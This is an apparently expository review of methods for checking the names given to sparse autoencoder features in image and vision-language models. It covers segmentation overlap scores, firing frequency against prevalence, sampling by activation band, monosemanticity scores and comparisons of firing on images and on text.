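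Testing on new images rules out chance matches, but not matches that arise because two things often appear together. A feature that responds to straw, for example, can still match the label "hen" because hens are often pictured with straw. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a solid breast spotted, or removed every instance of one object from a COCO scene. If a match is correct, the feature should activate when the edit adds what it was matched to and stop activating when the edit removes it.

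For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, even after subtracting the random baseline, while the response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Results on the COCO scenes were similar for three of the four types of autoencoder. Across all configurations on COCO, a better match did not predict a better response, and with single features the correlation was negative. Larger dictionaries probably contain more features that respond to something accompanying the label.

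### What the labels leave out

SAE features, like the neurons in Network Dissection, can only match concepts that someone has labelled. ADE20K's 150 classes don't include vanishing points, gaps between objects or graffiti, so a feature for any of these may be named after the class it overlaps most. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their method, including the test with edited images, which depends on the matching.

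People can judge features without a list of classes. In a study by Wittenmayer and colleagues, paid raters saw the five images that most strongly activated each of about 900 CFM features, with the active regions highlighted. They rated more than half of the features mostly or completely consistent. This method covers concepts that no dataset has outlined, but it again uses only the strongest images.

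Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, used software to draw the outlines instead. They attached a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 features to layer 25 of the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B, where each image occupies 576 positions. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most strongly. A larger VLM wrote an explanation based on the active regions of those images, and a language model shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks". A segmentation program then outlined whatever matched the phrase in the same five images, and Zhang and colleagues computed the IoU between the outline and the active region.

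Over a subset of 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, against 0.005 for a random baseline. Materials scored highest (0.39) and colours lowest (0.10), with scenes, objects, parts and textures all near 0.20. The baseline is easy to beat because it used five random images for each feature, and most of the 131,072 features will hardly fire on five random images, which makes the overlap close to zero whatever the explanation. Outlining the regions for a wrong phrase on the same five images would have been a harder test. There is also some circularity, because the phrase comes from the regions it has to match, so the score measures only whether the phrase fits those regions.

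The study gives good evidence that an explanation can be right despite a low IoU. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which the overlap is small but the explanation correctly describes the highlighted region. When human experts checked 60 explanations, they accepted 75 per cent, although the average IoU in the main test was only 0.20. The overlap can be small because the segmentation program outlines all the train tracks in a picture while the feature fires on only a stretch of them, or because the program fails to outline a colour at all.

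Low recall may only mean that the feature represents something narrower than the label. On the hen that covers 20 patches, a feature that fires only on the 4 patches of the head has a recall of 20%, while a feature that fires on 60 patches, covering the whole hen and a wide margin of farmyard, has a recall of 100%.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
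| Hen and surroundings | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Both IoU and F1 prefer the vague feature, though the other is a perfect detector of hens' heads. Klotz and colleagues allow for this when they assemble their groups. They recommend selecting features by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

By this formula, the head feature scores 0.56 and the vague one 0.38. Reporting precision and recall separately is simpler still, and when precision is high but recall is low, a reader can check where the missed patches are. If the feature consistently activates on the head and never on the wings, the label should be "hen's head", and outlines of parts would confirm it. If the missed patches are in a different place on every hen, fragmentation is more likely the cause. If the feature covers some hens completely and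 others not at all, it may respond to a particular breed or colour, and the comparison should then be between whole images.

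## How often and how strongly a feature fires

A heatmap shows one image at a time. Finding out whether a feature named "hen" also fires on ostriches, or on images with nothing visible in common, requires running the model over many images and counting those on which the feature fires. A few numbers per feature summarise the result. Researchers use them to decide which of tens of thousands of features to examine. The numbers can also show that a name is wrong, if the researcher knows how common the named thing is.

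### Four statistics

Lim and colleagues compute four statistics for every PatchSAE feature. Two of them describe its activations over a subset of the training images:

firing frequency = images on which the feature fires / all images

mean activation = sum of the positive activations / number of cases in which the feature fires

The mean activation excludes zeros, so a feature that rarely fires can still have a high mean, and one that fires often can have a low mean. According to Lim and colleagues, a high firing frequency indicates either a common concept or noise, and a feature with a high mean activation is more likely to represent something meaningful.

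The other two statistics use the ImageNet classes of the reference images. For label entropy, let S_c be the sum of the feature's activations on the reference images of class c:

p_c = S_c / Σ S_c

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero if every reference image belongs to the same class. If 16 reference images each come from a different class and activate the feature equally, the entropy is 2.77 (using natural logarithms, as below).

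Label standard deviation measures how far apart the classes are. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and related classes often have neighbouring numbers: "cock" is class 7 and "hen" is class 8. Lim and colleagues use the spread as a clue to how broad a feature's meaning is. If the class numbers of k reference images are c₁ to c_k, with mean c̄, the usual formula gives:

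s = √[(1/k) Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²]

Suppose three features each have eight reference images from one class and eight from another, all with the same activation:

| Classes of the reference images | Label entropy | Label standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cock (7) and hen (8) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Hen (8) and table lamp (846) | 0.69 | 419 |
| Lampshade (619) and table lamp (846) | 0.69 | 113.5 |

The standard deviation of the class numbers can distinguish a feature for chickens from a feature for hens and lamps, which entropy cannot do. But ImageNet numbers most man-made objects alphabetically, so the standard deviation is also large for a feature that responds to two kinds of lamp. The standard deviation is therefore a reasonable guide for animals but a poor one for other classes.

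A feature that responds to a single concept can still have high entropy. ImageNet has one class for hens and 118 for dog breeds, so a perfect "dog" feature would have a much higher entropy than a perfect "hen" feature. A perfect "blue" feature would also have high entropy. Both label statistics use only the reference images, so they contain no information about weak firing.

### The cluster of rare, weak features

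Lim and colleagues plotted each feature by the logarithms of its firing frequency and mean activation, and coloured it by label entropy. Most features fell into two large clusters, with a small one near the centre. Features in one large cluster fired rarely and weakly, and many of those with high entropy were uninterpretable. Features in the other fired often and strongly, and more of them were interpretable. Among the interpretable features, low entropy tended to indicate a specific class, while one feature with higher entropy represented a style shared by its reference images. Another feature fired on images containing the written word "MILK".

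Lim and colleagues caution that the statistics do not guarantee that a feature is interpretable. The plot is useful for deciding which features to inspect first, but a feature's position in the good cluster is not evidence for any particular name.

One of the first autoencoders trained on CLIP, a 2024 model that used the CLS token, had a similar cluster. The vast majority of its features fired very rarely and on images of unrelated classes. Their encoder directions were nearly parallel, so thousands of them amounted to a single feature. In a smaller version with 16,384 features, about 26 fired on an average image, but 6,458 fired on one image. Statistics computed separately for each feature would not reveal this duplication, because each of the 6,458 looks like a distinct rare feature. Finding it requires comparing the features' directions or checking whether they fire on the same images.

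Low frequency is not a fault in itself, since a feature for something that appears in one photograph in 10,000 should fire on about 0.01 per cent of them. Frequency also depends on the image collection. Dogs are the subject of about 12 per cent of ImageNet's classes, so a dog feature will fire far more often there than on photographs of kitchens. When Lim and colleagues applied PatchSAE to other datasets, a feature responded to the same concept if the dataset contained it. If the dataset did not, the feature's mean activation was low, the images that activated it most strongly were uninterpretable, or both. A feature can therefore look rare, weak and meaningless only because the collection contains nothing for it to respond to.

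### Frequency against prevalence

The share of images that show a concept is its prevalence. Precision and recall are linked to prevalence and firing frequency by a simple equation:

precision × firing frequency = recall × prevalence

Precision times firing frequency equals recall times prevalence, because both products equal the share of images on which the feature fires and the concept is present. Recall cannot exceed 1, so precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by firing frequency. Precision cannot exceed 1 either, so recall cannot exceed firing frequency divided by prevalence.

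Suppose 200 of 100,000 images show a hen (a prevalence of 0.2 per cent), and a feature named "hen" fires on 2,000 of the 100,000 (a firing frequency of 2 per cent). Even if the feature fires on every hen image, at least 1,800 of the images it fires on contain no hen, so its precision is at most 10 per cent. This limit follows from the two frequencies alone, without any heatmaps.

Suppose the feature's activation exceeds a high threshold on 150 images, and 135 of these show a hen. Above the threshold, precision is 135/150 = 90 per cent and recall is 135/200 = 67.5 per cent. The name "hen" therefore describes strong firing well but not firing in general. The other 1,850 images, on which the feature fires weakly, include at most 65 hens, or 3.5 per cent. That is still about 18 times the share of hens in the whole collection. Weak firing may therefore have something to do with hens, but taking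 it as a sign of a hen would nearly always be wrong.

Sixteen reference images would hide all of this. They come from the 150 strongest, nine in ten of which show a hen, so about 14 of the 16 would show one and the name would seem well supported. The mean activation would not clearly reveal the problem either. Suppose the 150 strong activations average 10, another 250 average 4, and the remaining 1,600 average 0.5. The mean over all 2,000 is 1.65, the same as for a feature that fires at 1.65 every time. A histogram of the activations would distinguish the two features.

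The check requires an estimate of how common the concept is in the collection. Labels provide this for the concepts they cover. For any other concept, someone has to look through a random sample of images and count how many contain it. A sample of 1,000 images from this collection would contain only about two hens. That is enough to reveal a mismatch by a factor of ten or more, but not to distinguish a frequency of 0.2 per cent from 0.3 per cent.

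### Sampling across activation bands

The remedy for relying on the strongest images is to look at weaker ones too. One divides the range of positive activations into bands, draws the same number of images at random from each, and has someone judge them without knowing which band they came from. The hen feature might give this result:

| Activation | Images in the band | Hens among 20 sampled | Estimated hens in the band |
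|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 150 | 18 | 135 |
| 2 to 8 | 250 | 4 | 50 |
| Above 0 and below 2 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates add up to 185 hens among 2,000 images, so precision over all firing is about 9 per cent. Averaging the three sample results without weighting them by band size would give 37 per cent, which is far too high. The band of weak activations is the largest and has the most uncertain estimate. Finding no hens among 20 images is compatible with a true share of up to about 14 per cent, or some 220 images, so this band needs the largest sample.

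The middle-band images without hens also help show what the feature responds to. If they show ducks and turkeys, the feature may respond to birds of a certain shape, and most strongly to hens. If they show empty barns, it may respond to the setting. If they have nothing in common, the weak activations may be noise or interference from superposition.

Banded sampling measures selectivity well but gives little information about coverage. If 185 of the 200 hen images are in the three bands, the other 15 are among the 98,000 images on which the feature doesn't fire, and a random sample of those would almost certainly miss them. To measure coverage, one has to start with images known to contain hens and count how many make the feature fire.

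### Patches, images and dictionary size

For an autoencoder that reads patches, "fires on 0.1 per cent" can refer to patches or to images, and the two can differ enormously. Take a feature that fires on 0.1 per cent of patches, with 196 patches per image. If the firings are scattered independently, the share of images with at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18 per cent. If the firings instead come 50 to an image, as they might for grass, the share is only 196 × 0.001 / 50, or about 0.4 per cent. In general:

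image frequency = N × patch frequency / m

N is the number of patches in an image, and m is the average number on which the feature fires in the images where it fires at all. Reporting both the per-patch and per-image frequencies therefore also shows how large an area the feature typically covers. Lim and colleagues count an image even if the feature fires on only one stray patch.

The share of images a feature fires on also depends on how many patches the encoder divides each image into. If a feature fired on 0.1 per cent of patches, independently of one another, it would fire on about 5 per cent of images with 49 patches and about 44 per cent of images with 576. Image frequencies from encoders with different patch grids are therefore not directly comparable.

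The training of the autoencoder has a large influence too. L0 is the number of features that fire on a vector, usually averaged over many vectors. Adding up the patch frequencies of all the features gives the same average number, so:

average patch frequency = L0 / number of features in the dictionary

On average, about 149 of PatchSAE's 49,152 features fire on each vector (this count is the L0), so the average feature fires on 0.3 per cent of the vectors. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports an L0 of 300 to 700 for the patches of ReLU autoencoders with the same number of features, so the average feature there fires on 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. In the paper's TopK version, k was set to 64 before training, so the average cannot exceed 0.13 per cent.

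*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) compares several autoencoders with 6,144 features, all trained on the same CLIP vectors for whole images. One type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reconstructs each vector several times during training, first from its 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. The loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. After training, every feature with a positive activation can fire.

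Zaigrajew and colleagues report the average share of features that stay at zero, from which the average firing frequency follows:

| Autoencoder with 6,144 features | Share at zero | Average image frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 55.3% | 45% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty (λ = 0.003) | 64.9% | 35% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights for all the errors | 74.8% | 25% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on the sparse reconstructions | 82.9% | 17% |

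The encoder and the images are the same in every row, so the differences come from the autoencoders. A rule such as "ignore features that fire on more than 20 per cent of images" would discard a typical feature from the first autoencoder and keep a typical one from the last. Comparing a feature's frequency with that of other features in the same dictionary makes more sense.

The limit on precision still applies to each feature, however the autoencoder was trained. Few nameable things appear in 45 per cent of photographs. If an autoencoder's average feature fires that often, most names can be accurate only when the feature fires strongly, and whoever names a feature should state the threshold.

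### More firing at the centre

Firing frequency also varies across the image. Joseph and colleagues averaged L0 separately for each patch position in CLIP ViT-B/32 and found that more features fire on central patches than on those near the edge. The pattern appeared in both the first layer they studied and layer 11. They suggest that the centre contains more information, which would make sense for photographs with the subject in the middle.

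Differences in average L0 across positions affect how to interpret a single feature's average heatmap. Suppose an average of 600 features fire on a central patch and 400 on a corner patch. A typical feature then fires 1.5 times as often at the centre as in the corner, whatever it responds to. A feature with that ratio is no more concentrated at the centre than a typical feature, and one that fires equally often everywhere is weighted towards the edges by comparison. Dividing the feature's frequency at each position by the average L0 there removes the shared pattern. A position detector should still stand out after this correction.

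The counts also vary widely between individual patches. Joseph and colleagues link this variation to patches with unusually long vectors. In a ReLU autoencoder, a longer vector can push many features above zero together, so some firings may reflect the vector's length more than anything specific in the patch. A TopK autoencoder allows the same number of features at every patch, so its L0 cannot show a centre effect even if the encoder has one.

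### What an activation of 15 means

Doubling the length of a feature's decoder column and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A feature with an activation of 4 and a column of length 0.5 therefore contributes as much as a feature with an activation of 2 and a column of length 1. Comparing their raw activations would make the first feature look twice as strong.

The penalty in a ReLU autoencoder makes this worse, because it depends only on the activations. Training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns, without making the vectors sparser. Joseph and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing every column at length 1. Where the lengths are not fixed, multiplying each activation by the length of its column makes the features comparable.

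With fixed lengths, an activation measures the size of a feature's contribution to the vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues rescale CLIP's vectors to an average length of √768, or about 27.7, so a feature with an activation of 15 contributes a component more than half as long as an average vector. A large activation does not show that the image contains what the feature is thought to represent, although Lim and colleagues describe the mean activation as the autoencoder's confidence.

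Zaigrajew and colleagues examined the distribution of positive activations over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On a logarithmic scale, the curve for the Matryoshka autoencoder bends twice, which suggests a mixture of different kinds of firing. Following earlier work on language models, they attribute the low activations to reconstruction of the input vector rather than to meaning. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by inspecting weakly activating images. If it is right, a firing threshold of zero includes many activations that a feature's name does not need to explain.

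The highest activations have a different problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked how many of the activations above 15 belonged to features with a valid one-word name. A name was valid if the word's CLIP text vector was close to the feature's direction, at least twice as close as the next best word's vector, and the closest among the words competing for that feature.

| Autoencoder | Activations above 15 | From features with a valid name |
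|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 113 | 6 (5%) |
| TopK, k = 64 | 18 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 128 | 3 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Matryoshka, more weight on sparse reconstructions | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 22 | 7 (32%) |

The autoencoder limited to 32 features per image produced the most extreme activations, and almost none of them came from features with a valid name. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the unnamed features behind these activations combine several concepts, because a tight limit forces each feature to account for more of the vector. This evidence is limited because the counts are small, only 140 of the 6,144 features in the first Matryoshka autoencoder had a valid name, and a feature can be consistent without matching a single English word. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the strongest features are the clearest.

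For the features with valid names, the images with the highest activations often showed almost nothing except the named thing. When one object fills a photograph, a single feature may account for most of the vector, but when the same object appears in a busy scene, that feature shares the vector with many others. A weak activation can therefore mean that the image contains less of the concept or more of everything else.

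### Frequencies within a class

When images are labelled, one can count how often a feature fires within each class. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for two features on the CUB bird photographs. The paper's TopK autoencoders take CLIP's CLS token as input and have 3,072 features, of which 64 or 256 can fire on an image, depending on the encoder. The average feature therefore fires on about 2 or 8 per cent of images.

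The strongest images for feature 511 show several species of gull, with grey upper parts and white underparts. The frequencies by species are more informative:

| Species | Share of images on which feature 511 fires |
|---|---|
| Western Gull | 97% (29 of 30) |
| Heermann's Gull | 93% (28 of 30) |
| Herring Gull | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Ivory Gull | 77% (23 of 30) |
| Least Tern | 77% (23 of 30) |
| Mallard | 77% (23 of 30) |
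| Horned Puffin | 53% |
| White Pelican | 40% |
| Brown Pelican | 17% |
| Red-breasted Merganser | 10% |
| Buntings, warblers, hummingbirds | near 0% |

The label "grey above and white below" fits the reference images but not these numbers. An adult Ivory Gull is white all over and a Heermann's Gull has a grey belly, yet the feature fires on most images of both. "Gull" is a better label, and "gulls and similar seabirds" is better than that, but neither covers the mallard, which is a duck. Water doesn't seem to explain the mallard responses, because mergansers are also ducks that spend most of their time on water, yet they score only about 10 per cent. The cause remains unclear, and the reference images alone would not have revealed the mallard responses.

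These percentages measure coverage, so judging selectivity requires comparing numbers of images. In the ten species with the highest frequencies, feature 511 fires on 244 images, of which 198 show gulls, including kittiwakes, and 46 show mallards or terns. Precision for "gull" is therefore 81 per cent within those ten species, and counting the puffins and pelicans lowers it further. The samples are also small. A result of 23 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 59 to 88 per cent, so the order of the species in the middle of the table means little.

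Chatzoudis and colleagues propose that feature 3067 responds to a head and throat pattern found in unrelated birds, roughly a white throat with a dark area around the eye. The feature fires on 60 per cent of Ringed Kingfishers, 40 per cent of White-breasted Kingfishers, 30 per cent of Belted Kingfishers, 23 per cent of Scissor-tailed Flycatchers and 17 per cent of Green Kingfishers. For a few seabirds and a grackle, the rate is 10 to 13 per cent.

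The frequencies support this name less well than the first one. Kingfishers account for 44 of the 65 firings in the listed species, which suggests that the feature is at least partly about kingfishers. The Pied Kingfisher, also in CUB, has a white throat and a black stripe through the eye, but it is not among the species with the highest frequencies. Even in the species where the feature fires most often, it does not fire on 40 per cent of the images. "White throat and dark eye" may describe what the images with the strongest firings share, but it does not predict which images the feature fires on.

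The comparison can also include how strongly a feature fires. To find features related to blond hair, Joseph and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on photographs of blond people with its average on photographs of other people, and kept the features for which the difference exceeded a chosen threshold. These averages include the zeros, so each equals the firing frequency multiplied by the mean activation when the feature fires. A feature that fires on half of the blond images at 2 therefore has the same average as one that fires on a tenth of them at 10. Reporting frequency and strength separately makes it possible to distinguish the two.

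### Scoring the similarity of the images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose the Monosemanticity Score (MS), a statistic that needs no labels, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures how similar the images that make a feature fire are to each other, giving more weight to images on which the feature fires more strongly.

The calculation begins with the vectors that a separate image encoder, DINOv2 in the main experiments, produces for the images. For images n and m, s_nm is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The feature's activation on each image is then rescaled so that its lowest value in the collection becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With ãₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is:

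MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a feature fires on two photographs of koalas, with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.9, and on one of a bus, with 0.1. The koalas have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the bus. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.09, so the score is (0.9 × 0.8)/1.09 = 0.66. Without the denominator, a feature that fires on few images would score close to zero over a large collection, however similar those images were.

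Pach and colleagues use all the images because no fixed number of top images suits every feature. This helps in the hen example, where the 150 strong images account for 45 per cent of the total activation, so pairs of strong images have only 21 per cent of the weight. If those pairs have an average similarity of 0.7 and all other pairs 0.05, the score is about 0.18. The 16 strongest images alone would give a score of around 0.7.

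Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement in a study with 1,000 questions and 71 participants, described in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. For each question, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features or neurons, and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority choice counted.

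The majority of participants agreed with the score in 82.8 per cent of cases when the differences in score were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, little better than guessing, for differences below 0.1, and 100 per cent for differences between 0.8 and 0.9. The score is therefore reliable for telling a very uniform set of images from a very mixed one, but not for ranking two features with similar scores. Participants saw only the images on which each feature fired most strongly, so the study does not test whether the score handles weak firing correctly.

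Pach and colleagues used this measure to compare autoencoder features with the original neurons of CLIP ViT-L. In each layer they examined, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had neurons, about 90 per cent of its features scored higher than the neurons. Allowing fewer active features per image raised the scores but worsened the reconstruction. The autoencoder explained 31.3 per cent of the variance in the vectors with one active feature and 74.9 per cent with 50.

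Part of the gap between features and neurons probably arises because the score depends on how often each is active. A feature is zero on most images, so those images get no weight. A neuron usually has some activation, positive or negative, on every image, and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 puts a typical activation near the middle. Nearly all pairs of images then count about equally, and the score approaches the average similarity of random photographs, even if the neuron's 16 strongest images all show parrots. The gap is good evidence that features are more selective than neurons over the whole range of activations, but it exaggerates the difference in their top images.

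Firing rarely can also raise a feature's score. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a feature. When the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, the highest score reached 1.00 in every layer. Scores overall, however, rose only until the dictionary was about four times the size of the layer, and then declined. A high score is therefore more impressive for a feature that fires on 500 images than for one that fires on three, and reports should give the firing frequency alongside the score.

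The score also depends on which images DINOv2 places close together. A feature that fires on everything blue may score low because DINOv2 does not group a blue car with a blue bird. A feature that fires on both photographs of spiders and the written word "spider" could also score low. DINOv2 was trained without text, so it is unlikely to place the two close together, even though a person would easily see what they share.

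## Comparing firing on images with firing on text

In a VLM, unlike an image-only model, researchers can test a feature's name on text as well as images. If a feature stands for hens, it should fire on photographs of hens and on the word "hen" or a caption about hens. Straw often appears in photographs of hens, but the caption "a hen sitting on her eggs" doesn't mention it, so a feature that fires on both the photographs and the caption is less likely to be a straw feature. The spider neuron that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP belongs to the image encoder and fires on the word "spider" only when the word appears in a picture. It is therefore not an example of a feature that fires on both images and text input.

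How one counts firing depends on the model. An autoencoder trained on CLIP's image and caption vectors gives each feature one activation per image and one per caption. One can compare the share of images on which a feature fires with the share of captions, but there is no heatmap because each image has only one activation. In LLaVA, the autoencoder reads the vector at each position in the language model's input, so one counts firing per token, separately for image tokens and text tokens. Because the question usually follows the image, attention can carry image content into the text tokens. A feature that fires on "animal" in the question may be responding to a hen in the picture, so testing whether it fires on text alone requires text without an image.

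### The modality score

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared how features fire on images and on text in four models: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which match images with text, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. The study applied autoencoders to 600,000 vectors per model, computed from COCO images and captions. The autoencoders used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

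For each feature, the study computes an "energy", which is its average activation with the zeros included, or firing frequency times mean activation. The modality score is the share of energy that comes from images:

modality score = image energy / (image energy + text energy)

A score near 1 means the feature fires almost only on images, and a score near 0 means it fires almost only on text. Suppose a feature fires on 2 per cent of images with a mean activation of 0.3, and on 1 per cent of captions with a mean of 0.2. The energies are 0.006 and 0.002, so the score is 0.75. A feature that fires equally often on both but three times as strongly on images also scores 0.75.

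In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with some features around 0.5. Nearly all the energy belongs to features that fire on one modality. This result doesn't seem to depend on the particular training run. In an autoencoder on SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features had about 99 per cent of the energy. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained it from different random starts, these strong features reappeared with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. Changing the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image changed the number of features of each kind, but the strongest stayed much the same. Some rare features, such as one for yaks, were coherent but might not reappear after retraining.

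For most features, then, failing to fire on text is weak evidence against the name. A "hen" feature that fires only on photographs may still be a good hen feature for images. A score of 0.5 isn't enough to support a name either, because the score compares only how much the feature fires on images and on text, not what they are about. A feature that fired on photographs of hens and captions about trains could score 0.5.

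### One concept, two features

If one feature fires on pictures of surfboards and another on captions about them, the test has to compare the pair. Papadimitriou and colleagues do this with a bridge score. For image feature i and text feature j, it multiplies two quantities:

bridge score = average of (zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × cosine between the two decoder directions

The average runs over matching images and captions. It isn't corrected for how often each feature fires, so two very common features can get a high value partly because they often fire together. A correlation would remove that effect. One image feature for surfboards had high bridge scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

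Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the cut-off in the autoencoder causes much of the split. Suppose a feature's value before the cut-off is 0.22 on a typical hen caption and 0.18 on a typical hen photograph, and only values above 0.20 survive. The feature then fires only on captions, although its response to the photographs is almost as strong. To test whether this was plausible, they used each feature's direction alone to guess whether a vector came from an image or a caption. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, but many of the highest-energy directions separated the two almost perfectly. Looking at the values before the cut-off would reveal features that narrowly miss firing on the other modality.

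Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, offer another explanation, that the model represents a concept in different directions for images and text. They trained separate autoencoders on image and caption vectors and paired features whose activations correlate across matching images and captions. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball have a correlation of 0.67, but their directions are about 55 degrees apart. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a simplified autoencoder with very sparse activations and at least two features per concept, giving each direction its own feature approximately minimises the reconstruction error. Some of the measured angle may come from training, since the Kempner results show that even autoencoders trained on the same vectors differ in their rare features. Each explanation could be right for different features.

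Researchers differ on whether forcing images and text to share features reduces reconstruction quality. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, train an autoencoder on the assumption that a truly shared concept has the same average energy in images and text. They report better alignment with no loss of reconstruction quality, whereas Lee and colleagues argue that aligning activations must reduce it somewhat if the directions differ. The choice of autoencoder also affects the scores, so the number of "multimodal features" found depends partly on that choice. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It produced many more features with scores near 0.5 than a standard autoencoder.

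### Naming features by words

*Sparse CLIP* builds sparse features into CLIP itself instead of using a separate autoencoder. The team widened CLIP's final output to 55,296 numbers, applied ReLU so that none could be negative, and trained the model from scratch to match images with captions. In the sparser of the two large versions, about 0.5 per cent of the features fire on a given input. Most features fire on both images and text, according to the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues used.

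The training objective helps explain the difference. If z holds an image's activations and t a caption's, their similarity is:

similarity = Σ zᵢtᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖t‖)

A feature that fires only on images adds zero to the sum for every caption, so it does almost nothing to distinguish the right caption from a wrong one. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct CLIP's ordinary vectors doesn't favor features that fire on both images and text in this way, because a feature that fires only on images can still reduce the reconstruction error. The result for Sparse CLIP therefore doesn't show that ordinary CLIP has many undiscovered shared features.

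Because the features fire on text, the team could name them directly from words. They took the first word of each synonym set in WordNet and added the 20,000 most common English words, for a vocabulary of 98,619. For each feature, they found the words and the images that activated it most strongly, drawing the images from a random sample of 80,000. They report that the words and images matched for most features. One example is a "dog" feature that fires on photographs, abstract logos and written text.

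A feature the team calls "British" shows how a feature's name can depend on whether someone looks at images or text. The images it fires on most strongly show currency, buildings and food, while the words are mostly names of cities. Someone who saw only the words might name it "British cities" and not expect it to fire on a plate of food, while someone who saw only the images might name it "British culture" and not expect a list of cities. The name "British" covers both the images and the words. The team saw the same preference for city names in many geographical features.

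The difference could come from the words and images tested as much as from the feature. A single word such as "food" or "money" doesn't suggest Britain, but a city name can, and a photograph of a city has to show something specific, such as a building. Testing phrases such as "British food" and "a pound note" would show whether the feature responds to more than place names in text. The word list, like a set of reference images, also leaves out weaker responses, and it always has a top word, even if the feature fires only weakly on it.

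A feature's name can also become wrong as training continues. The team examined saved versions of the model from 1 per cent of the way through training to the end. Most features already fired on both images and text at 1 per cent, but some later changed their meaning completely. One went from "goatee" to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham. Agreement between images and text at one stage of training therefore doesn't justify keeping the name for a later version of the model.

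### Longer and more numerous image tokens

Raw comparisons between image and text tokens inside a LLaVA-type model are unreliable because the two differ in scale. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that image tokens entering the language model in LLaVA-1.5 have an average vector length of about 40, with very wide variation, while text tokens average 1.08. *Beyond Semantics* gives ranges of 10 to 1,000 for image tokens and 0.3 to 1 for text tokens on COCO. *LatentLens* (2026) found longer image tokens in all nine combinations of vision encoder and language model it covers, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

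In a ReLU autoencoder, length can decide whether a feature fires. If the encoder's row for a feature has length 1, and one leaves out the centring step, the activation is:

activation = ReLU(length of the token × cosine with the feature + b)

Suppose b is −2. An image token of length 40 that barely resembles the feature, with a cosine of 0.1, gives 4 − 2 = 2, so the feature fires. A text token of length 1.08 that points exactly in the feature's direction gives 1.08 − 2 = −0.92, so the feature doesn't fire. Under TopK, both tokens have the same number of active features, but the activations can still differ greatly in size. Rescaling every token to the same length before it enters the autoencoder removes this problem, provided the autoencoder was trained on rescaled tokens.

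The number of tokens also affects how often a feature fires at least once per input, as it does between encoders with different patch grids. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, so a feature that fires at random on 1 per cent of tokens will fire at least once in 99.7 per cent of images, but in only 18 per cent of questions with 20 text tokens. Counting per token corrects for this, but not for a difference in how many features fire on each kind of token. If the average feature fires on 0.9 per cent of image tokens and 0.3 per cent of text tokens, a feature that fires on 0.9 per cent of both is average on images but fires at three times the average rate on text.

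Similar problems can affect CLIP-type models, even though their vectors usually have the same length. COCO has about five captions per image. If one sums activations instead of averaging them, a feature that is equally active on each image and caption gets a modality score of 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. *From Flat to Hierarchical* multiplies text energy by one fifth before computing the scores, presumably for this reason. The Kempner formula uses averages, so it doesn't need the correction.

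It is safer to test images and texts separately than to compare the two directly. This means setting a firing threshold for each modality and measuring the feature's precision and recall for hens within it. A feature that does well on both can be called a hen feature, whatever its modality score.

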